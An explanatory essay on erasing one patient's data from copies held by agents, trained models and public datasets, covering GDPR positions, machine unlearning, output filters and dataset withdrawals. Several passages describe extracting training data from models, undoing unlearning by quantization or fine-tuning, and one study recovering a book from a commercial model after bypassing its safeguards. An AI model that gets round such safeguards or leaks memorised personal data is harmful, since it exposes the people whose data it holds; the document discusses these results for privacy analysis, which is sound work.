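Both protocols allow extensions, so two organisations could agree on a deletion message without waiting for a new standard. The clinic and the charity could add it to the contract clause that already requires them to forward withdrawals. Acting on the message would be harder than defining it, because the recipient's memory software would need the lineage to identify what to delete, and most of the systems researchers have tested do not keep it.

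The journalist has signed no such contract, so the clinic has to ask by ordinary email. Even if the journalist agrees to drop the story, deletes the clinic's message and confirms this in good faith, copies of Mira's data may remain. If the journalist uses an agent to sort incoming mail, it may have summarised Mira's story the day it arrived and saved a note that she is available for interviews. The clinic should ask specifically about notes made by assistants and other software, because the journalist may not think to check them.

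## Removing a person's data from a trained model

The last of the eight copies of Mira's data is the model that a developer trained on the public dataset. If a chatbot built on this model gives a stranger details of her illness, the answer is personal data, and the European authorities agree that the GDPR applies to it. They disagree about whether the model's weights also contain personal data. If they don't, Mira can ask the developer to correct or block the chatbot's answers, but she has no right to have the model itself changed.

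### Whether a model contains personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. Before training, software cuts every text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each token with a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the weights to reflect how likely each token is to follow others. "Mü" often comes before "ller", but it also comes before "he" in "Mühe", the German word for effort. The Commissioner therefore regards the weights as a description of language. Unlike an IP address or a vehicle number, a fragment such as "ller" does not point to a particular person.

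Researchers have nevertheless extracted training text from models, including people's details. The Commissioner answers that under EU case law, a way of identifying people counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Extraction requires expertise, money and access to the original training data to check the results, and German criminal law may forbid some of it. One team reported spending only $200 on an attack, but the Commissioner objects that this figure covers the queries but not the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Denmark's authority had also decided in 2023 that models contain no personal data, because it saw a model as similar to a statistical report.

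The argument from fragments would also wrongly imply that a compressed file contains no names, because computers store every text as numbers and no single byte of the file contains a name. The test is whether someone can get the text back. The Commissioner replies that no key restores a model's training data the way a key restores an encrypted file. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but one recognisable sentence about Mira would be enough to identify her, and a neighbour who got that sentence from a chatbot could recognise her without checking the training data.

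Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain aspects of data protection* (2024) rejected any general answer. It accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone using reasonable means could extract their data from the weights and very unlikely that a query would produce those data, deliberately or by accident. A model trained on a particular person's recordings to imitate their voice can never be anonymous. For other models, the result may depend on who has access, because a model that anyone can download faces more attackers than one that only a company's employees can use.

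The French authority, the CNIL, applies the same test and expects most large language models to fail it. It says that models trained on public sources can generally provide information about real people, especially public figures. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a developer should test its model for extractable data. One sign is the presence of identifying details, which Mira's page contains. If her illness is rare, the page is also an outlier, and models tend to memorise outliers first. But they also tend to memorise repeated text, and her page may appear only once.

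The CNIL recommends starting with simple attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public text but none of the reports. The hospital can either assume the reports are as easy to extract as the public text and apply stricter safeguards, or try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

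Two later developments, one in data protection and one in copyright, weaken the Hamburg position. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 accept the assumption that people generally obey the law, but evidence that they break it in comparable situations can rebut that assumption. A contract that forbids extraction does not count as a legal prohibition, and a developer should not rely on attackers' lack of motivation. Data can also stop being anonymous when extraction methods improve. In November 2025, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that a model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised, although its weights represent them only as probabilities. Copyright law and the GDPR apply different tests, but the court did not accept that information disappears when a model stores it as numbers.

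*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that a model that memorises personal data could itself be personal data. The EDPB's test seems the most reasonable of these positions because it depends on what people can get out of a given model. The test's weakness is that developers can show only that a model resists the attacks they tried.

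### Looking for one person in the weights

The developer also has to find out whether its model has memorised anything about Mira. Training spreads the influence of each page over many weights, and the CNIL accepts that developers cannot currently list everything a model has memorised about one person. It recommends that they query the model with a prepared set of prompts and ask the person for further information to help the search. Mira could supply the first half of a sentence from the charity's page, and the developer could see whether the model completes it. If the developer still has the training data, it can first check whether the data includes her page.

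A matching answer does not prove that the model memorised Mira's page. A model trained on thousands of patients' stories can produce a plausible one that happens to fit her. The chatbot may also have searched the web and found the charity's page, in which case taking down the page, rather than changing the weights, solves the problem.

If the developer finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorised their data. This answer is honest, but Mira could do little with it.

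### What each method costs and leaves behind

| Method | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | The full cost of training | Older versions of the model, and whatever other pages contain about her |
| Training in separable parts | A small share of the full cost for one request, most of it for many | The same |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually far less than retraining | Possibly the information itself, in a form that is harder to reach |
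| Filtering outputs | A little computing for every answer | The weights, unchanged |

The first two methods achieve exact unlearning, which means that the result is a model that training without Mira's page could equally well have produced. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that results from training on a dataset *D*, and let *U* be the model that results from removing a page *x* after training. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

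P(*U* ∈ *S*) = P(*A*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*).

Approximate unlearning requires the two probabilities only to be close. A common version of the definition is

P(*U* ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*A*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is practically zero, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Researchers can prove such limits for some simple models. For large language models they generally cannot, and they use "approximate unlearning" for almost any edit that is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen the data.

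### Retraining without the data

Retraining means deleting Mira's page from the dataset and training the model again. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of processor time to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million. A developer that collected 1,000 withdrawals before retraining would spend about $62,000 on each, not counting staff and testing.

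The new training run has to start from weights that were not trained on Mira's page. Developers often produce a new version by training an existing model further, which does not reliably remove anything. A developer could restart from a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on the page, but training usually mixes pages from all sources from the beginning.

Retraining also requires the original data. The CNIL does not require a developer to keep a dataset solely for retraining if the developer cannot identify people in it. A developer that deletes its training data early, as privacy advice often recommends, may therefore lose its best way to erase one person from the model.

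### Training in separable parts

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. To classify a new item, the system runs all the models and takes a majority vote. If Mira's page is in part 7, it can influence only model 7, so the developer deletes the page and retrains only that model.

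With 20 equal parts, one request requires repeating at most a twentieth of the training. The developer can reduce this further by splitting each part into, say, ten slices, training first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and saving the weights after each stage. If Mira's page is in slice 8, the first seven stages didn't use it, so retraining can start from the weights saved after the seventh. If the computation for each stage is proportional to the amount of data it uses, removing a page from a random slice requires repeating 70% of the part's training on average, or 3.5% of the whole.

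The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 people withdraw consent and their pages are scattered at random over the 20 parts, any given part has a 19/20 chance of being unaffected by one request and a (19/20)²⁰ = 0.36 chance of being unaffected by all of them. The requests therefore affect 64% of the parts on average, or about 13 of the 20. With 100 requests, the figure is over 99%. Collecting requests and handling them together still helps, because retraining a whole part separately for each of the 20 people would take as much computation as training everything once.

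In the original experiments, SISA removed items from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On a harder image classification task, it was only 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

SISA is poorly suited to large language models. Each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, the system would have to run 20 models for every answer, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote on a paragraph. Also, if another website had reposted Mira's story, the second copy could be in a different part of the training data.

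FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, adapts the idea to language models. Each data owner trains a module on its own data, and the developer joins the modules to a shared model. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's module without retraining the rest. The charity could withdraw its whole collection of patient stories this way, but to remove only Mira's page, it would have to retrain its module without that page.

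### Editing a finished model

Approximate unlearning usually works by adjusting the model's weights to make it worse at predicting Mira's page, the reverse of what ordinary training does. At the same time, the unlearning software trains the model on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. This may take hours, whereas the original training took months.

The first widely used tests of removal methods date from 2024. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, trained models on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove some of them. None of the methods it tested produced a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on those authors. MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, tested eight methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of them reduced verbatim copying, but they also damaged the models' general abilities and worked poorly when removal requests came one after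 another, as they would for a developer that receives withdrawals every week.

Both tests mainly measured how the edited model answered questions. Later researchers changed the model again to see whether the information returned.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values, and people routinely use it to run models on cheaper computers. The paper examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models still had an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The likely reason is that these methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase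 the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.3 for both values.

Further training can also restore removed information. Deeb and Roger (2024) removed a set of facts from models, then trained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. For facts first learned in pre-training, this recovered 88% of the original accuracy. Their results also suggest that tests like TOFU, which teach a model new facts just before removing them, make unlearning look more durable than it is. Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a little training on general information about Harry Potter, without the removed text, and it again reproduced passages from the books. Che and colleagues (2025) could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training.

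These experiments mostly concern famous books, general knowledge and dangerous science, which appear in many places in training data. If a model was trained on Mira's page only once, there may be less to recover. But the model's developer can't safely assume this, because models also tend to memorise rare details.

More durable methods exist, but they require more computation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that first suppresses the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trains a partly randomised copy to imitate the suppressed model's answers. The copy resisted further training about as well as a model retrained without the data, using 60% to 80% of the computation, which is still a lot for one person's request. Keeping data out of training is much easier than removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) excluded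 text about biological threats from the training data, and the resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of training on such text.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) state that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology.

### Filtering outputs

A filter is separate software that checks a chatbot's answers and blocks or changes some of them. The developer can activate it the same day, so it is useful until a new model is ready. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* says the EDPB expects developers to use updated filters for sensitive data and to delete such data from the dataset immediately after collecting it.

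The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have objected. A general rule might detect any private person's name in an answer and replace it with a code. A list has to identify each person, which is the suppression paradox again, and it can also reveal who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone except Mira, a user may guess that she asked for erasure.

This problem appeared in ChatGPT in late 2024, when users noticed that it stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to give certain names, and quickly compiled a list of them. Several belonged to people who had publicly complained about false answers, such as the Australian mayor Brian Hood. Another, David Mayer, is shared by many people, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

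Neither kind of filter is likely to catch Mira's story if the answer gives only her town, her age and her illness. Determined users can also get around filters. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recovered almost the entire first Harry Potter book from a commercial Claude model after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1. The book must appear in training data far more often than any patient's story, so the experiment is better evidence about the filters than about how much of Mira's story a model has memorized.

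### Removing data and preventing outputs

Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing information from a model and stopping a system from producing certain outputs, and that doing one does not achieve the other.

A filter stops the output but leaves the information in the model. Retraining without Mira's page is exact unlearning by definition, yet the new model could still produce her story if its training data included a repost. It could also piece the story together from a local news item about the clinic and a forum comment about one of its patients, or a user could paste the story into the chat and ask for a summary. Cooper and colleagues add that harm often depends on what somebody does with an answer, which nobody can control by editing weights. They conclude that lawmakers should not treat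 unlearning as a general solution for privacy, copyright or safety.

The critique is convincing, but the law does not always require complete removal. The EDPB lists techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data among the safeguards that can help a developer rely on legitimate interests. It also suggests letting people report memorised data so that the developer can try to unlearn it. Approximate unlearning can be enough here because it only has to reduce the risk. The CNIL goes further and accepts filters as an answer to an erasure request if retraining would be disproportionate and the developer shows that users cannot circumvent them. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection considers that erasure concerns only a system's inputs and outputs, so on that view a good filter could satisfy the duty completely.

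Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data remain in the weights, and that an authority that counts filters in the developer's favour is rewarding effort. The article also criticises the EDPB for taking flexible rules on sensitive data from a case about search engines, because a search engine can remove a result for one person and anyone can check that it has gone, while a model's developer can only hide the information.

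The first objection is too strong. Mira's greatest fear is that people will learn about her illness, and a working filter makes this less likely. However, it protects her only while everyone uses the model through the developer's system. A filter is therefore a reasonable safeguard while the model stays on the developer's servers, but it is a poor substitute for erasure once the weights have left them.

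### The CNIL's advice on retraining

CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) makes retraining the default response to an erasure request if the model is not anonymous and the developer still has the training data. The developer may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. The usual time limit of one month, extendable by two months, still applies.

Suppose Mira's request arrives on 1 March. The developer deletes her page from the dataset, switches on a filter and tells her by 1 April that it needs more time. It should then have a retrained model by 1 June. If the next training run is not due until September, the CNIL allows the developer to rely on the filter until then. The developer should also tell her which parts of her request it has carried out, because deleting her page from the dataset does not change the existing model.

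Retraining has to be proportionate, which means weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could do against the money, computing and staff the developer would need and the environmental damage retraining would cause. The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes their official role, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In the second, a model for insurers reveals how much money a claimant received, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Mira is closer to the claimant, because she is a private person and the data concern her health. If her page is in a very large model, however, the solution may well be a filter rather than retraining. The CNIL warns that if unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can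 now refuse.

A new model helps only if people use it, so the CNIL expects the developer to supply the updated version to its customers, if necessary under a contract that requires them to use the latest version. It also expects the developer to encourage anyone with an older version to delete or replace it. The CNIL considers it good practice to publish news of these updates, so that people like Mira can see how far the developer has complied.

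The easiest measure is to wait before training. In its 2024 draft, the CNIL recommended a reasonable wait between assembling or publishing a dataset and training a model on it, so that people could object while deletion was still easy. Its 2026 summary also recommends a delay, between informing people and training. The EDPB lists a similar waiting period among its safeguards. None of the three documents specifies how long the wait should be.

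The wait does little for people who never learn that they are in the dataset. The EDPB's scraping guidelines accept that a developer with data about thousands or millions of people may not be able to write to each of them, and may instead publish a notice on its website, which Mira has no reason to visit. The wait would help her more if the developer checked the public dataset for deletions again the day before training, because the compiler might by then have removed her page at the charity's request.

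### Released weights, fine-tuned versions and distilled models

If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, a retrained version doesn't replace the old one, because the developer cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or stop people from using them. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. Many of these were repeat downloads by the same users, but even a small fraction of a billion is more people than any developer could contact.

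The EDPB notes that a developer that erases unlawfully processed data may have to notify the organisations that use its model. This is practical for paying customers with a contract and for people who registered to download the model, but not for those who got the weights from a repost. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the developer's filter. They also routinely compress models or train them further for ordinary reasons, which can revive removed information.

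Companies may also fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own data, for example to answer customers' questions. The new version starts from the old weights, so it can retain anything they contain about Mira. If the original developer retrains the model without her data, each company would have to download the new weights and repeat its fine-tuning, and it may no longer have the data or staff to do so.

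Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The smaller model doesn't receive the larger one's weights, so it inherits Mira's story only if the answers it is trained on contain the story or something close to it. This makes an inherited copy less likely but harder to trace, because the smaller model's training records may list millions of generated answers and no page from the charity. Distillation can spread information or remove it, depending on the source model. Lee and colleagues distilled from a model in which they had already suppressed the unwanted knowledge, but someone who distils from the original model may copy the information that the developer later tries to erase.

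Retraining the original model changes none of these descendants. Mira would have to make a request to each of their developers, most of whom she could not name. Any developer could claim that its version is anonymous, and under the EDPB's case-by-case test the result could differ from one version to the next.

### When a regulator orders a model deleted

According to the EDPB, European authorities can fine a developer that trained a model on personal data unlawfully, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the data concerned. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the entire dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The CNIL says it may require retraining or removal after a serious incident in which somebody extracts personal data from a model that its developer believed to be anonymous.

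No European data protection authority appears to have used this power against a large language model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads supervision of several global technology companies under the GDPR, is at an earlier stage. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it announced that it had been engaging with several of these companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

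The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered the deletion of models, and its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, resembles a failed withdrawal of consent. According to the FTC, the company promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely until at least October 2019. It also used some users' photos to develop facial recognition software. A settlement that the FTC made final in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete deactivated users' photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

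The FTC based its order on the fact that Everalbum had built the models with photos it had obtained or kept improperly, so nobody had to show that a model had memorised a particular face. This avoids the dispute about what weights contain. But such an order is a heavy penalty to impose because one patient has withdrawn consent, and the FTC used it against a company it accused of deceiving its users. The order may also have done Everalbum fairly little harm, because the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model built without any Ever users' data.

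## Copies held by unknown parties

Mira knew which developer to ask to retrain its model. But while her story was on the charity's website, any search engine, archive, crawler or reader could copy it without telling the charity. Nobody has a list of these holders, so nobody can send them a notice. Article 17(2) of the GDPR still requires the charity to take reasonable steps to inform them, but does not specify those steps.

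### Reasonable steps for a web page

Before deleting anything, the charity should write down the exact addresses of the page and the photo, because archives and many datasets file their copies by address. It can then look for the page in two large collections, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and Common Crawl. The Wayback Machine lets anyone read old versions of websites. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies several billion pages a month and gives them away, and many developers train language models on them. The collections overlap only partly, according to Crawlback, a tool that finds deleted or changed pages in Common Crawl, so the charity has to check both. Searching the web for the photo and for a distinctive sentence from the page may turn up reposts.

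| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the page and the photo file | Stops new visits and new copies | Every existing copy |
| Ask search engines to drop the address | Makes the page harder to find | Copies in archives and datasets |
| Ask archives to remove their copies | Stops people from reading the old page there | Copies that others took from the archive |
| Ask the compiler of a dataset, then its host | Protects against future downloads | Earlier downloads |
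| Put a removal notice at the old address | Informs holders who check the page again | Holders who never check |

A "noindex" tag asks search engines to leave a page out of their results, but a crawler has to open the page to read the tag. If the charity also uses its website's robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to open the page, they won't read the tag, and the address may stay in the results. Deleting the page and requesting its removal from the results avoids this problem. If another website has reposted the story and won't take it down, Mira can ask the search engine to remove the repost from the results of searches for her name, a right that the Court of Justice recognised in 2014.

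The compiler of a dataset can usually delete a single entry, but a host such as Hugging Face, where many AI developers share datasets, may only be able to block the whole dataset. If the clinic's staff took the photo, the clinic probably owns the copyright and can also send American hosts a copyright notice. Hosts have a strong reason to act on a notice because ignoring it can make them liable for the infringement.

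The removal notice should include the date and a request that holders delete their copies, without naming Mira or explaining why the page was removed. The server should also return the standard code for a permanently deleted page, so that software can detect the withdrawal.

All of this might take an employee a day, which is reasonable for a patient's health data. Searching every public dataset for her story would be an unreasonable amount of work.

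### Chats that disappeared from Google

ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), a post by the search marketing firm Growtika, lists CVs, business plans and confessions with real names among the results. This was a problem of consent, since many users probably hadn't realised what they were agreeing to. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI acted to remove the conversations from search results, but apparently not from archives.

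Morris (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI ended what it called a "short-lived experiment" after a news report on the conversations. OpenAI also added noindex tags and asked Google to remove the pages. Nearly 50,000 conversations disappeared from Google's index, but Digital Digging and the researcher Nicolas Deleur found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine (*ChatGPT Confessions gone*, 2025). As of 2 August, OpenAI had not asked the Internet Archive to remove them, according to Growtika. The count in 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* also covers other companies' chatbots and probably overlaps with the 110,000. Neither count measures how many of the chats contained anything private.

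BeyondMachines points out that deleting a shared conversation from ChatGPT's history did not delete its public link, which users had to remove on another page. The search engines and the archive also had their own copies, which users had to get deleted separately to undo the sharing.

### Face datasets that researchers kept using

The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn comes from DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two collections for training software to recognise people. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), DukeMTMC contained footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus, used without the consent of the people in it. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of face photos from the web. Both were withdrawn in spring 2019 after an investigation by the researchers Harvey and LaPlace. The two cases therefore concern personal consent, though Microsoft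 said only that its "research challenge is over".

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked for surviving copies of the datasets and read roughly a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something made from it.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | None found | Available from Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive |
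| Derived datasets still available with original images | 2 | 5 |
| GitHub repositories still offering trained models | 0 | 20 |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |

If the sample is representative, researchers used the two datasets or their derivatives about 365 and 270 times, respectively, in 2020. The true figures are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative.

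Removing the original files did little because most researchers were not using them. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, contains images of people cropped from the Duke footage, and was much more popular than the dataset it came from. Someone who downloaded it might never have visited Duke's website. No single host can delete a file shared through Academic Torrents, because users download pieces of it from each other's computers.

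The withdrawals also removed information that might have discouraged further use. Duke's page stopped loading, and Microsoft's contained only filler text. Neither had a notice that people should stop using the data. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M, which prohibited redistribution, disappeared with Microsoft's page. Of 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, only three kept its restriction to non-commercial research.

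*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Use may well have fallen by then, but comparing this figure with the earlier 21 is risky because the two come from different search methods.

Conferences could have done more than the datasets' creators. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan report at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after the takedown, many at leading conferences. A conference can reach people whom no one else could have contacted by asking authors which datasets they used and rejecting papers that used withdrawn ones.

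### Whether compilers read public notices

Scientific journals already have a well-developed system of public withdrawal notices. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models. It estimates that the collection contains about 12,229 of them, or 32%. Among retracted papers in health and biology, the share is 48%.

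All the papers in the search were retracted before December 2022, and a compiler could have used a public list to filter them out. The result suggests that few compilers will look for a small charity's removal notice. However, these papers involve neither consent nor copyright, and nobody had failed to delete them, since journals normally leave a retracted paper online with a warning.

People also ignore the notices. The study drew another 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research. OpenAlex correctly marks 392 as retracted, yet later work cited 212 of the 397 a year or more after their retraction. Some of those citations may have criticised the papers, but the study's method for checking this failed its own quality test.

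### Children's photos in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, contains links to 5.85 billion captioned images. Its publisher, the German non-profit LAION, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. During the review that followed, Human Rights Watch reported links to family and school photos of Australian and Brazilian children whom nobody had asked for consent.

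LAION removed the links that matched the 399 it received, although it could confirm private information in only some of them (LAION, 2024). It published the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, and Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the reported photos were gone. Human Rights Watch had checked less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries, so photos of many more children are probably still in it. Old downloads of the dataset and models trained on them also still exist.

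Because the dataset stores links, deleting a photo at its original address prevents anyone from using any copy of the dataset to download it again. People who had already downloaded the photo still have it. Removing a link from the dataset, however, leaves the photo online, as LAION's spokesperson told Fortune (2024).

The caption stored with a link can still identify the person in a photo after the link stops working. Human Rights Watch found a picture of two boys whose caption gave their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. Mira's caption might name her illness, so the compiler has to delete the whole entry even after the photo is gone from the web.

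People also have trouble finding their own entries. LAION-5B's creators had pointed to a website that searched the dataset's images and would let people request removal. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the site is no longer accessible, although anyone can still run its code on their own computer. Few patients would know how to do that.

### Using versions to show what has gone

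LAION gave holders of old copies a way to clean them without downloading the dataset again. A holder compares its copy with Re-LAION-5B and deletes every entry that is missing from the new version. LAION cannot tell who has done this.

Publishing such a list would normally also help people who want the withdrawn material. LAION reduced this risk by removing about 65 million entries at once, most of them harmless but rated by its filters as possibly unsafe. The children's links make up fewer than one in 160,000 of the removed entries, so they are hard to pick out.

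A small dataset gives no such protection. If version 5 differs from version 4 only because Mira's page is missing, anyone with both versions can see that she withdrew. To prevent this, the compiler can collect several withdrawals before publishing a new version, or remove some other entries at the same time. Waiting leaves her story available for longer, so it is better to suspend downloads of the old version immediately and publish the new one later.

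Access rules affect how effective a new version of a dataset is. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a video dataset for deepfake research that only approved researchers will be able to download. Its creators will record every recipient, notify them of each withdrawal and require them to delete the withdrawn person's data. The creators will also delete the fake videos made with that person's face or voice.

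*HABIT* (2026) presents a robot-training dataset under an open licence. If a participant withdraws after publication, the dataset's creators will remove that person's videos from their own mirrors within 14 business days and leave them out of later releases. They warn in the consent form that nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Participants can therefore withdraw fully only before publication, while the creators can still delete everything, including back-ups. Because only about ten people took part, anyone comparing two versions could easily tell whose videos had been removed.

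The Stack, a collection of public source code from the BigCode research project, lies between these two. Developers can check whether their code is in it and ask BigCode to leave it out of the next version. The terms of use also require everyone with an older version to switch to the latest usable one, so an opt-out can reach existing copies, but only if their holders check for new versions. Opting out can involve both copyright and consent, because programmers own their code and often put their names and email addresses in it.

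### How deleting one dataset led to larger ones

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a Hugging Face employee, published a dataset of one million posts from the social network Bluesky, with information about who wrote each one. He removed it a day later and apologised for violating principles of consent, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*.

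His apology spread widely, and other people responded with new datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* identifies these and at least six more on Hugging Face, and reports that some of the people involved wanted to annoy the users who had complained. Making these datasets did not require van Strien's file, because Bluesky publishes a live feed of all its posts.

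The case mainly shows the risk of leaving the original page online. Once the charity has deleted Mira's page, nobody can scrape it from there again. The case also gives a reason to contact archives and dataset hosts privately before posting a public notice, because the notice might lead someone to look for the page in an archive.

Some of the new compilers argued that anything posted publicly is available for any use. Neil Brown, a lawyer whom 404 Media consulted, said that the GDPR "simply does not work that way". He added that it does not automatically apply to everyone who processes Europeans' data. The GDPR generally covers a compiler outside the EU only if the compiler offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Mira might therefore find a copy of her story but have no right under the GDPR to make its holder delete it.

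### Common Crawl and the publishers

Common Crawl's dispute with news publishers is about copyright, but Mira could run into the same technical problem. The publishers want Common Crawl to remove articles it has already copied, and in November 2025 The Atlantic accused it of misleading them about whether it had done so. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, denied this and explained how it handles removal requests. It leaves the pages' addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools, but it does not edit the archive files because that would break their "integrity". A page may therefore still be in the archive even if a search finds no captures of it.

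Hiding the address would protect Mira from a curious neighbour, who would probably use a search tool. It would not keep her story out of a training set, because developers download the archive files in bulk and can read everything in them.

The immutability that Skrenta describes is as much a policy as a technical limit. Common Crawl could write a new file without Mira's page, correct the index and delete the old file. That would be expensive for a small team with many petabytes of data, and researchers who had used the old file could no longer reproduce their work exactly. Those are reasons to handle requests in batches, but they hardly justify keeping a patient's health data available forever.

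News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), sent in April, says some publishers had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier without success. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a second trade body's legal demand in June. According to Search Engine Land, that letter says Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying, then cited technical costs and delays. These accusations come from one side of a dispute, but they are broadly consistent with Skrenta's account of the files.

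BREIN, a Dutch copyright enforcement group, is more positive in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It says that Common Crawl made two million newspaper articles "inaccessible" at BREIN's request. Given Skrenta's explanation, this could mean that the articles are hidden but still in the files.

BREIN had more success with a Dutch dataset of books, news and subtitles, which it had taken down in August 2024 (Reuters, *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*, 2024). But GEITje-7B, a language model trained on that dataset, stayed available until BREIN had it taken offline in January 2025.

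Common Crawl also publishes a list of websites that have sent it legal requests, which it presents as a way to alert organisations that use its data (Common Crawl, 2025). The News Media Alliance objects that the list includes no instruction to leave the material out, and that the link to it is one of 27 at the bottom of the home page. A clear instruction that software can apply would make the list much more useful. But the list suits publishers better than patients, because an entry with the web address of Mira's story would lead readers straight to it.

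### Why a signal on the website does not reach old copies

A robots.txt file contains simple rules, such as a request that Common Crawl's crawler stay out of the folder "stories". A crawler that complies reads the file before it copies anything, but compliance is voluntary. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reports that Bluesky acknowledged this when it compared its planned consent settings to robots.txt.

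Suppose a crawler copied Mira's page in May and the charity changed its robots.txt file in December. The crawler will read the new rule on its next visit, but a developer who already has the May copy has no reason to visit the charity's website. The May copy doesn't contain the rule, because robots.txt is a separate file that covers the whole site. If somebody reposted the story on another website, that website's robots.txt file applies to the repost.

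Anyone can read robots.txt, so the charity should block the whole folder and not name Mira's page.

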